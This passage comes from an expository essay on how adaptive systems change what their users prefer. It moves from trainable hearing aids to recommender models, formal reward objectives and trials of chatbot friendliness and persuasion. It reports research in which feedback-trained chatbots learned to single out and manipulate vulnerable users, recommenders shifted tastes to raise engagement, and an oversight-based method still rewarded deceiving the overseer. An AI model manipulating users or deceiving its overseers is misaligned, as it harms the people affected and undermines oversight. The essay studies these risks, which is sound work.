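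The speech results make it harder to use a speech test to separate real improvement from expectation. A listener who believes in her aid may try harder to follow the words, though the trial with the "digital" label found no effect of expectation on speech tests. Still, if an audiologist tells Joan that more gain will help and her score then goes up, the score alone can't show that the gain was responsible.

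Asking users for feedback can change how they rate their hearing aids. In *Focusing on positive listening experiences improves hearing aid outcomes* (2023), researchers asked 11 experienced wearers to report good listening experiences through an app over three weeks, while 10 others wore the same model without this task. Those who reported good experiences rated their aids higher. They may have noticed benefits they would otherwise have missed, or they may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Either way, a device that prompts users only for good experiences should get better ratings than one that prompts them for complaints, whatever settings it uses.

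### Whether a shifted preference is a worse one

None of these experiments shows that people ended up wanting the wrong thing. In the trial with high and low starts, the low start produced greater satisfaction with loudness, while the high start left people with more audible speech. Taylor treats the choice as a matter of the clinician's philosophy. A clinician whose main aim is a contented patient has a reason to start low, while one who cares most about the patient understanding speech has a reason to start at the prescription.

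Mueller and Hornsby take the second view. After their trial, 55% of participants were using at least 10 dB more gain for soft speech than before, which they call a good thing. They did not measure satisfaction afterwards, but argue that people would have turned the aids down if the extra sound had bothered them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the same people had also been satisfied with the lower gain, so their satisfaction doesn't show which setting is better.

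The question is more pressing when the audiologist means to change the preference. In his slides *Trainable hearing aids*, Mueller (2013), who was a consultant to Siemens, suggests an approach for a new wearer who finds the proper gain unacceptable. The audiologist starts the gain 5 to 8 dB lower and has it rise by 1 dB a week, hoping the wearer won't notice. Mueller expects this to fail if she has a volume control, because she will turn the aid down by 1 dB for every 1 dB it goes up. But 1 dB is only about half the just noticeable difference for speech, so she could easily miss each weekly increase.

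To judge whether the result is better or worse, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the starting setting. Satisfaction and the wearer's choice of gain both depend on it. Speech understanding in noise is a better candidate if neither the wearer nor the tester knows which setting is in use, and hours of daily wear would show whether she tolerates the sound. These measures could conflict. Joan might understand more of a café conversation at 25 dB but take the aid out an hour earlier, and a hearing test can't determine how much the conversation matters to her.

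## Formal models of a system that changes what its user wants

While a trainable hearing aid moves its setting towards what the wearer chooses, she may be getting used to the setting it already has. Her preference and the aid's setting can then meet at a gain that differs from both the one she originally wanted and the one the manufacturer originally set. An invented model with two equations shows where they meet.

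### Two adjustments at once

Let p be the gain Joan prefers and s her aid's setting, both in decibels above or below her prescription. In each period, perhaps a week, her preference moves towards the setting by a fraction a of the gap between them. The aid moves its setting towards her preference by a fraction b of the same gap:

new p = p + a(s − p)

new s = s + b(p − s)

Each period multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b, so if a + b is more than 0 and less than 2, the gap shrinks to nothing. Meanwhile, b·p + a·s stays constant, because each period adds ab(s − p) to the first term and subtracts it from the second. When p and s meet at a common value x, that constant equals (a + b)x. If p0 and s0 are the starting values, then

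x = (b·p0 + a·s0) / (a + b)

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.1, and Joan at first prefers her prescription, so p0 is 0. If the aid starts 6 dB too high, her preference is 1.8 dB and the setting is 5.4 dB after one period. After two periods, the preference is 2.9 dB and the setting is 5.0 dB, and both end at 4.5 dB. If the aid starts 6 dB too low, both end at −4.5 dB. The final settings are 9 dB apart, like the average gap in the 2008 trial with high and low starts. Any values where a is three times b would give the same final gap.

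Joan ends up content either way. The aid gives her exactly the gain she now prefers, so she has no reason to touch the control, and a satisfaction survey would suggest a perfect fit. In this model her preference would have stayed at 0 without the aid, so the whole shift is system-induced.

The shift is smaller when the aid learns faster. If b were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the high start would end at 1.5 dB, because the aid would reach Joan's preference before her preference had moved far. Slower learning averages out noisy answers, but it also makes the first setting matter more, because the wearer has longer to get used to it.

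### What the final setting reveals

Suppose an audiologist knows that Joan's aid started at 6 dB and ended at 4.5 dB, and wants to work out what she originally preferred. The formula for x gives one equation with two unknowns, p0 and the ratio of a to b. If Joan did not adapt, p0 was 4.5 dB. If her preference and the aid moved equally fast, p0 was 3 dB, and if her preference moved three times as fast as the aid, p0 was 0 dB.

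A complete weekly record of the settings would not show whether Joan's preference had moved. If it had been fixed at 4.5 dB and b had been 0.4, the settings in the first four weeks would have been 6, 5.4, 5.04 and 4.82 dB, exactly as in the example where her preference moved up from 0. Knowing b would distinguish the two cases, but b depends on how fully Joan uses the control as well as on the aid's learning rule, so even the manufacturer knows only part of what determines it.

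*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies only on the records has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them. More records of the same kind do not lower this minimum, but an intervention or a reliable statement from the person about what she wants can.

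Restarting the aid at a different gain is an intervention. According to the model, the difference between the two final settings is a/(a + b) times the difference between the two starting gains. Here the final settings differ by 9 dB and the starting gains by 12 dB, so a/(a + b) is 0.75. Substituting this into the formula for x gives a p0 of 0. If Joan's preference had been fixed at 4.5 dB, the aid would have ended at 4.5 dB both times.

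This works only if Joan's preference has returned to its original value before the second start. If the low start immediately followed the high one, her preference would begin at 4.5 dB and the aid would end at about −3.4 dB. The same calculation would then give 1.6 dB for p0, which is wrong. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning different people to the two starts, but they then learn the group's average preference rather than Joan's.

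Even when the calculation works, a good fit does not prove the model correct, because its two unknowns can be chosen to match almost any pair of final settings exactly, provided they are closer together than the starts were. A wearer who accepts any setting within 4.5 dB of her prescription could also end at 4.5 and −4.5 dB without any change in preference. A third start at 12 dB would test this explanation, since she would still stop at 4.5 dB, while the model predicts 9 dB. But an anchored wearer, who has a fixed preference of 0 dB and always moves only a quarter of the way there, would also end at 9 dB. Only a separate measure, such as blind comparisons, could distinguish the anchored wearer from one whose preference has shifted.

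The last case is an instance of a known problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rationally she pursues them from observation alone, without assumptions about what she ought to want. The economic theory in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) is more encouraging, because in it preferences that evolve from within can produce patterns of choice that no model with outside causes of change can reproduce. Rich enough data can therefore sometimes rule out a whole class of explanations, but two final settings are not enough to do this.

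### When a system gains from the change

Joan's hearing aid only follows her choices, so it does not benefit from her adaptation. A recommender system may benefit when its users' preferences change, because some users are easier to please than others.

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a person reading news about a single issue. Her opinion lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes one side or the other. After each article, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and the article's position. She clicks on half the articles if she is neutral and on all of them if she fully agrees. The recommender mostly shows whichever side has earned more clicks per article so far, and occasionally tries the other. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender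 System* (2025) describes a version of this model as one of the first to cover the full loop between recommender and user.

If her original opinion and the articles have equal weight, a neutral person who sees only one side will settle at 0.5 and click on 75% of the articles instead of 50%. The recommender gains clicks by changing her opinion, although it contains no instruction to do so. In Rossi and colleagues' simulations, personalization made opinions more extreme, and making recommendations more random reduced both this effect and the number of clicks. Unlike Joan in the two-equation model, this reader is always pulled back toward her original opinion.

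*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models a user whose tastes have no tendency to return to where they started. Her liking for an item ranges from −1 to 1, and each item she sees moves her tastes towards it if she likes it and away from it if she doesn't. With a step size of 0.1, her liking for an item that starts at 0.2 rises to 0.47 after ten showings and to 0.96 after thirty. A system that maximizes ratings can therefore find an item she mildly likes and keep showing it, without needing to know much else about her. Her later ratings will then be poor evidence of her original tastes.

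Dean and Morgenstern propose that the system should instead try to keep preferences roughly where they started. They show how to do this when the available content is varied enough, and give conditions under which a system can infer the original preferences even though each recommendation alters them. This goal is attractive for news, but it could prevent an adaptation that Joan would welcome.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated recommenders that could serve users' existing preferences or change them. They trained two recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. One learned to maximize engagement over a whole series of recommendations, and the other, called myopic, maximized it only for the next recommendation. The long-horizon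 recommender got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same content by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one scored 1.99.

The researchers also estimated how preferences would have developed with a recommender that picked content at random, their approximation to having no recommender. Adding these estimated preferences and users' initial preferences to the training objective lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score by initial preferences to 6.21. The improvement is partly expected, because the researchers trained the system on the same measures they used to judge it. They also designed the simulation so that some preferences were easier to satisfy than others, and acknowledge that real settings may not be like this. The study shows that a system can act on an incentive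 to influence users' preferences, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Whose evaluation counts

A system that may change its user's preferences needs a rule for deciding which preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the options using an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

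Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates an action, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which is the value she would give to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The transition probabilities cover her cognitive state as well as the world, so an action can change both. For Joan, θ might be "new to amplification" or "adapted to it", and the actions might be different gains.

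In either cognitive state, Joan can evaluate every month of the fitting, including the months she spends in the other state. If no policy is best according to every cognitive state she could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. Treating her cognitive state as another part of the world would not remove the ambiguity, because a designer would still have to decide which state to use to evaluate each month.

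The researchers define a policy as influencing the person if her cognitive states develop differently than they would under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. This definition is broad because it includes changes that are only side effects of pursuing something else.

An invented fitting shows what is at stake. Joan's audiologist can give her low gain, high gain or no aid in each of three months. The value of a month depends on which Joan evaluates it:

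| Action | New Joan | Adapted Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Low gain | 2 | 1 |
| High gain | −1 | 4 |
| No aid | 0 | 0 |

Joan begins as new Joan. One month of high gain permanently turns her into adapted Joan, and nothing else changes her. The inaction policy is to give her no hearing aid. The best plan for new Joan is three months of low gain, while the best plan for adapted Joan is three months of high gain, so the fitting is normatively ambiguous.

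### Eight objectives for one fitting

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. This table describes each in words and applies it to the fitting.

| Objective | What the policy maximizes | Choice for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of each month's value to the Joan who lives through it | High gain (7, against 6 for low) |
| Final reward | The sum of all months' values to the Joan who exists at the end | High gain (12, against 6) |
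| Initial reward | The sum of all months' values to the Joan who exists at the start | Low gain (6, against −3 for high) |
| Natural-shift reward | The sum of each month's value to the Joan she would have been that month under inaction, averaged if this is uncertain | Low gain (6, against −3) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which she develops as she would under inaction | Low gain (6, against 0 for no aid) |
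| Myopic reward | This month's value to the present Joan, ignoring later months | Low gain (2, against −1) |
| Privileged reward | The sum of all months' values to one Joan whom the designer selects | Low gain for new Joan, high gain for adapted Joan |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: it accepts policies that every Joan rates at least as highly as inaction, and that cannot be improved for one Joan without making them worse for another | Low gain, or one or two months of high gain |

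With constant high gain, real-time reward counts −1 for the first month and 4 for each of the next two. Final reward leaves out new Joan's discomfort because it uses adapted Joan's evaluation of all three months. Under final reward, high gain would score higher than low gain even in a one-month fitting, since adapted Joan would give that month 4, while new Joan gives a month of low gain 2. The argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight, but the system can change the person who does the judging.

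Some existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommenders that maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because an answer can change a rater's mind before she judges it. They note that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions. For instance, if each reply counts as a single action, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

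*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

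#### Lock-in and initial preferences

Initial reward removes the system's reason to please a future Joan, but it can lead to lock-in. Suppose Joan turns the gain up herself in the first month and adapts. A device that still serves her initial preferences would give her low gain for the other two months. She would value each of those months at 1, instead of the 4 she could have had with high gain. Asking her again later may not help if the system has already influenced her, since she may endorse the preferences it gave her.

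A system can also change a person by serving their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because that is what he would have wanted initially.

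Natural-shift reward avoids lock-in if the person's preferences would have changed anyway, because it updates along with them. It makes no difference in Joan's fitting, since she never adapts without high gain. It also does not help the poet, who would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

#### Adding up different selves

Real-time reward requires new Joan's numbers and adapted Joan's numbers to be on the same scale. Suppose adapted Joan used numbers half as large, giving high gain 2 and low gain 0.5. She would still prefer high gain, but its total over three months would fall from 7 to 3, and real-time reward would favour low gain. We could not tell from her choices which scale was right.

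This can lead to a policy that the person opposes both before and after the change. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the original person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person values them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but real-time reward favours influence in every period except the last because the influenced person gives everything higher scores. For a hearing aid, this would mean a policy of changing Joan so that she gives more generous ratings. New wearers in the study by Dawes and colleagues reported much more improvement than their speech scores showed, so a device trained on their reports could have this problem.

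ParetoUD does not have to compare the scales. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every Joan to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Constant high gain fails because new Joan rates it −3, below the 0 she gives to having no aid. Three other plans pass. Two months of high gain and one of low gain get 0 from new Joan and 9 from adapted Joan, one month of high gain and two of low gain get 3 and 6, and constant low gain gets 6 and 3. The two Joans rank these three plans in opposite orders, so the audiologist still has to choose between them.

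#### The choice of baseline

Three of the eight objectives depend on what counts as inaction. In Joan's fitting, inaction means no hearing aid, but an audiologist might reasonably say it means the clinic's usual practice. ParetoUD requires that no one be worse off than under inaction, so if the usual practice is constant low gain, it allows nothing else, because any month of high gain would make new Joan worse off. The same is true if the usual practice is constant high gain, because any month of low gain would make adapted Joan worse off.

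With constant high gain as the baseline, constrained real-time reward switches to high gain too. Joan has to adapt in the first month, which takes high gain. Once adapted, she values each further month of high gain at 4 and of low gain at only 1. Natural-shift reward gives a stranger result, with low gain in the first month and high gain in the next two. It uses adapted Joan's values for the second month because she would have adapted by then under the baseline. But low gain in the first month has kept her from adapting, so she still has new Joan's values in the second month and dislikes the high gain.

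With a real hearing aid, constrained real-time reward would also rule out giving the wearer an aid at all if even low gain gradually changes what she wants and the baseline is no aid. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction was the only policy this objective allowed. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or restrict the system so much that it may do nothing useful.

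### How far ahead the system plans

If Joan's fitting lasts two months instead of three, real-time reward favours low gain, because high gain is worth −1 + 4 = 3 and low gain is worth 4. Over H months, constant high gain is worth 4H − 5 and constant low gain 2H, so high gain is worth more when the fitting lasts three months or longer. Over ten months, high gain is worth 35 and low gain 20.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for finite problems with deterministic outcomes, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If she can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than the best she could get without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. Joan can average 4 after the change and at most 2 without it.

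The proof compares every policy that avoids the change with one that brings it about as soon as possible and then does well. The loss from bringing about the change occurs only once, while the advantage afterwards grows with every period. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is some horizon beyond which the policy that brings about the change does better than all those that avoid it. The size of the initial loss affects only how long that horizon must be. If new Joan valued her first month of high gain at −100 instead of −1, real-time reward would still favour it in a fitting that lasted 53 months or more. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that influence is good for the person who goes through the change.

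Shortening the horizon can prevent influence that takes several steps, either by making it impossible to learn or by leaving too little time for it to be rewarded. It doesn't remove the incentive for influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommender less later. A system that optimises only for the next click will favour clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

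There may be no single safe horizon length. In one example, the reward from influencing the person falls by one each period. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one period and not worthwhile with two to five. It is the best policy with six to 15 periods, and stops being worthwhile at 16. When a system can influence people in several ways, a longer horizon might remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for encouraging addiction.

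It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the most total viewing time over the rest of the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time, but its prediction includes time spent on later videos. If the company keeps retraining the system on the results of its recommendations and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will approach the policy that long-horizon training would have produced.

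Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that the training method can affect whether a system learns to change the data it will later see. In a simple prediction task, making a bad prediction made later targets easier to predict. Systems trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Systems trained with an added outer loop, which repeatedly replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, often did, because the loop selected for results over a longer period. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier actions, solved the problem in the simple tasks but worked poorly in the news simulation.

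A more recent method, *MONA* (2025), trains a system only on immediate reward and on the approval of each action by an overseer, who can take long-term effects into account. The system provably has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for example by making a harmful action look beneficial. For a hearing aid, the overseer might be the audiologist or Joan herself. If it is Joan, the system could distort the judgement that the method relies on to protect her.

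### The same numbers in a different case

Now suppose the three actions in Joan's fitting belong to a companion chatbot. Low gain becomes brief, useful answers, high gain becomes constant messages pressing the user to confide in the chatbot, and no aid becomes no chatbot. A new user values the brief answers at 2 and the constant messages at −1. After a month of constant messages, she is attached to the chatbot and values the messages at 4 and the brief answers at 1.

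The numbers are the same as before, so each objective gives the same recommendation. Real-time and final reward favour the pressure, and ParetoUD allows one or two months of it. But many people who would accept a month of uncomfortable gain for Joan would object to a month of pressure on this user. A rule based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with another pair of examples. A recommender can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy content. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman into exercising, and she is later glad of the nudges. Both cases have the same numbers in the model, but most people would probably judge them differently.

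The numbers may leave out facts that explain the difference. Joan may follow more conversation after she adapts, and her audiologist can tell her in advance what to expect. The chatbot user may see less of her friends. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could get every relevant fact from a person and put it into a reward function. Someone would also have to decide which facts are relevant, which already requires judging which influence is acceptable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole societies, whose values also change over time.

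The formal model is also limited for hearing aids because its reward functions evaluate actions but can't directly express a wish to change or stay the same. New Joan may dislike high gain and still want to become comfortable with it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and makes the development of preferences the main thing to govern.

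Even a simple version of this would distinguish the two cases. Suppose new Joan valued becoming adapted at 3, on top of her monthly values. She would then rate constant high gain at 0 instead of −3, and that plan would pass the unambiguous-desirability test. If the new chatbot user dreaded becoming attached and valued that change at −5, every plan that included a month of pressure would fail the test.

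## Evidence from people using AI systems

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have tested something milder than the hypothetical companion chatbot that presses its users to confide in it. As in the hearing aid trials, participants used one system repeatedly and rated it over time, so the researchers could see whether its appeal lasted.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

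In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they tried to befriend the user. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A multiplier between −1 and +1 set the strength, and at 0 the model behaved as usual.

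The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. Each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparing one session with a month of use is less reliable than comparing the versions within a trial.

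After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (those with a positive multiplier) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

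Ratings of helpfulness, by contrast, stayed stable over the month, and the two kinds of model differed by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about ±2 points. Friendliness made the conversations more pleasant at first but did not make them seem more useful.

A developer who tested these models for one session would have picked the same winner as one who tested them for twenty, but would have overestimated its lead almost threefold. Developers usually train chatbots on people's reactions to single interactions, when friendliness appeals most, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be why chatbots have become so sociable. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The trend fits their explanation, although developers may also have made their models friendlier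 on purpose.

Gatehouse's hearing aid study also found that a first-day test undervalued the option that improved with use. The two studies are similar only in that respect, because Gatehouse measured how well people understood speech, while Kirk and colleagues measured how much people enjoyed a conversation.

Dropout is less of a worry here than in the hearing aid studies. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session. But the researchers paid them £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so their attendance doesn't show whether they would have kept using the chatbot unpaid.

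### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something she enjoys less and less, as when she checks her phone every few minutes long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in their participants, using engagement and likeability ratings to measure liking and several other measures for wanting.

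The researchers' main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Overall, it rose by about 1.9 points a week. The researchers estimate that it rose by about 1.3 points a week with the most reserved version and 2.5 with the friendliest, which means that much of the rise had little to do with friendliness.

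Most of the increase came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good. In earlier weeks, they had stopped only for the weekend. People may have been sadder because they were losing more, even if they were no more attached than before.

The participants' plans are better evidence. Before and after the month, the researchers asked participants how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. In the main trial, after adjusting for the first answer, this likelihood was 5.8 points higher among people who had used the relationship-seeking versions than among those who had used the relationship-avoiding ones. Because the versions were assigned at random, the chatbots' behaviour caused this difference. This is a system-induced change in what people say they want, although they may not act on it. In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points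 and not statistically significant.

A test of actual behaviour gave weaker results. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The rate was highest with a moderately friendly version, but it did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. They found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of developing dependency. But about a quarter of people would show this pattern if random fluctuations made each measure equally likely to rise or fall. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding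 one.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was as friendly as theirs at 0.28, so the level that produced the most attachment isn't far from what people already use.

The month of use had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, whichever kind of version they used. Joan, by contrast, may at least hear better once she gets used to more gain.

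### Persuasion in ordinary use

A chatbot could also change what its users think about the world. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

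The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because in ordinary use a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

Covert arguments may still persuade people who hear them, because the small effect is an average across users who often raised the policy and users who hardly ever did. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. However, in a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes, brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

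When people do debate an AI, it can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other skilled persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The amount of information may explain much of the gap that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found, because an open conversation about a subject delivers far more of it than a remark slipped into a chat about something else.

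Frequency may matter for other kinds of influence too. In Kirk's trial, the chatbot was friendly in almost every message, just as a hearing aid applies its gain to every sound the wearer hears. The covert chatbot's arguments appeared only when the policy came up. People may plausibly adapt more to a constant feature of a system than to an occasional one. But the two trials also measured very different outcomes, so comparing them can only suggest this.

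### How much answers change without an AI

Before attributing a change in someone's answers to a system, we need to know how much those answers would have changed without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this for a moral question. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any history of violent crime.

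Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions over about two weeks, and six of these pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions. No AI advised them or acted on their answers, so AI influence can't explain why their answers changed.

#### Response stability

Response stability is the share of times a person gives her more common answer to a repeated pair. If she sees a pair six times and picks patient A five times, her response stability is 83%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who chose by tossing a coin would average about 66% over six showings, because one patient would usually be picked more often by chance.

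On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced. Like response noise in listening tests, this inconsistency can occur without any change in preference. Someone with a constant 80% chance of picking patient A will pick the other patient 20% of the time, and any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time.

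Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's choices are more than random noise, because people were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. But the standard model of noisy choice predicts this too, so we can't tell from this pattern whether people really changed their minds or the changes were just noise.

#### Model stability

The second measure, model stability, can detect changes that six repeated pairs might miss. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs, and calculated

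model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.7. Someone who stopped caring about criminal records between sessions would get a lower score, even if her answers to the six repeated pairs stayed the same.

Sixty noisy answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so two models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed. Agreement was lower between sessions that were further apart, which is stronger evidence that preferences changed because a constant amount of noise would not produce that pattern. However, the correlation was weak (−0.12).

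The clearest sign of drift comes from the 153 people who were in the less stable half on both measures. A model was trained on each person's answers from one session and tested on their later ones. For three of the four training sessions, the model's errors in this group increased with the time since training. Noise alone would not make the errors grow over time, though it would make the model inaccurate.

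These people may have changed because they thought harder about what matters or because they tired of the task. The more stable participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had made up their minds or were saving effort. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to learn people's reasons.

The survey may itself have influenced the answers, even though it involved no AI. Someone who completed all five sessions judged 300 pairs of patients, and had probably thought little about kidney allocation before. Hearing aid trials that ask wearers to compare settings at every visit can influence answers in the same way.

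### Simulated users and changing values

Researchers can't observe real people's underlying preferences and have to infer them from noisy answers. In a simulation, researchers set the preferences themselves, so they can check whether a system satisfies those preferences. This was one reason Carroll and colleagues used simulated users in 2022 to study recommenders that benefit from shifting their users' tastes. They noted that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice.

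Their users followed a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, a user balanced her current tastes against tastes that the recommender seemed likely to serve better. Users with particular tastes chose more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to push other users towards those tastes.

The researchers also tested whether a company could detect the problem before releasing a recommender. They trained a second model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop. They scored each recommender by adding up how well its content suited users' current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have had with random recommendations. The long-horizon recommender had an estimated score of 8.91 and a true score of 6.33. The version trained with a penalty for shifting preferences had an estimated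 score of 14.87 and a true score of 16.05.

The check ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated the difference between them by almost 40%. This was a favourable test, because the researchers had given the model the correct rule for how users choose between items.

In 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind extended this kind of modelling to whole populations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated person has values V and a personal assistant with an estimate M of those values. There is also a set of values E that suits current conditions in society. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random exploration, the model is

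new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant learns about the person at rate λ, as a trainable hearing aid learns from Joan. The person drifts towards the assistant's picture of her at rate α, as Joan gets used to her aid. A new rate, w, is how fast the person learns from the world around her.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, her values end up behind them by

(v / w)(1 + α / λ)

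The default values are 0.1 for both α and λ, 0.05 for w and 0.002 for v. With these, the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence on her. If α rises to 0.5, the lag grows to 0.24.

She is unlikely to notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is only v / λ, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant influences her. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it misjudges them, so she would still use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, a form of lock-in that can occur even though the assistant keeps updating its estimate.

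Faster learning reduces the lag, which falls from 0.08 to 0.048 when λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and α stays at 0.1. The researchers also propose weakening the assistant's influence whenever a person's values are far from those that suit current conditions, but someone would have to decide which values suit them. The model also counts falling behind social change as a loss, although the researchers accept that resisting such change can be morally necessary.

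The model uses no human data, so the size of α is a guess. The trial of covert persuasion suggests that α may be small for opinions on policy. But people may be less inclined to resist the simulated assistant, because it draws them back towards views they already held, whereas the chatbot in the trial argued against its users.

### Training on users' approval

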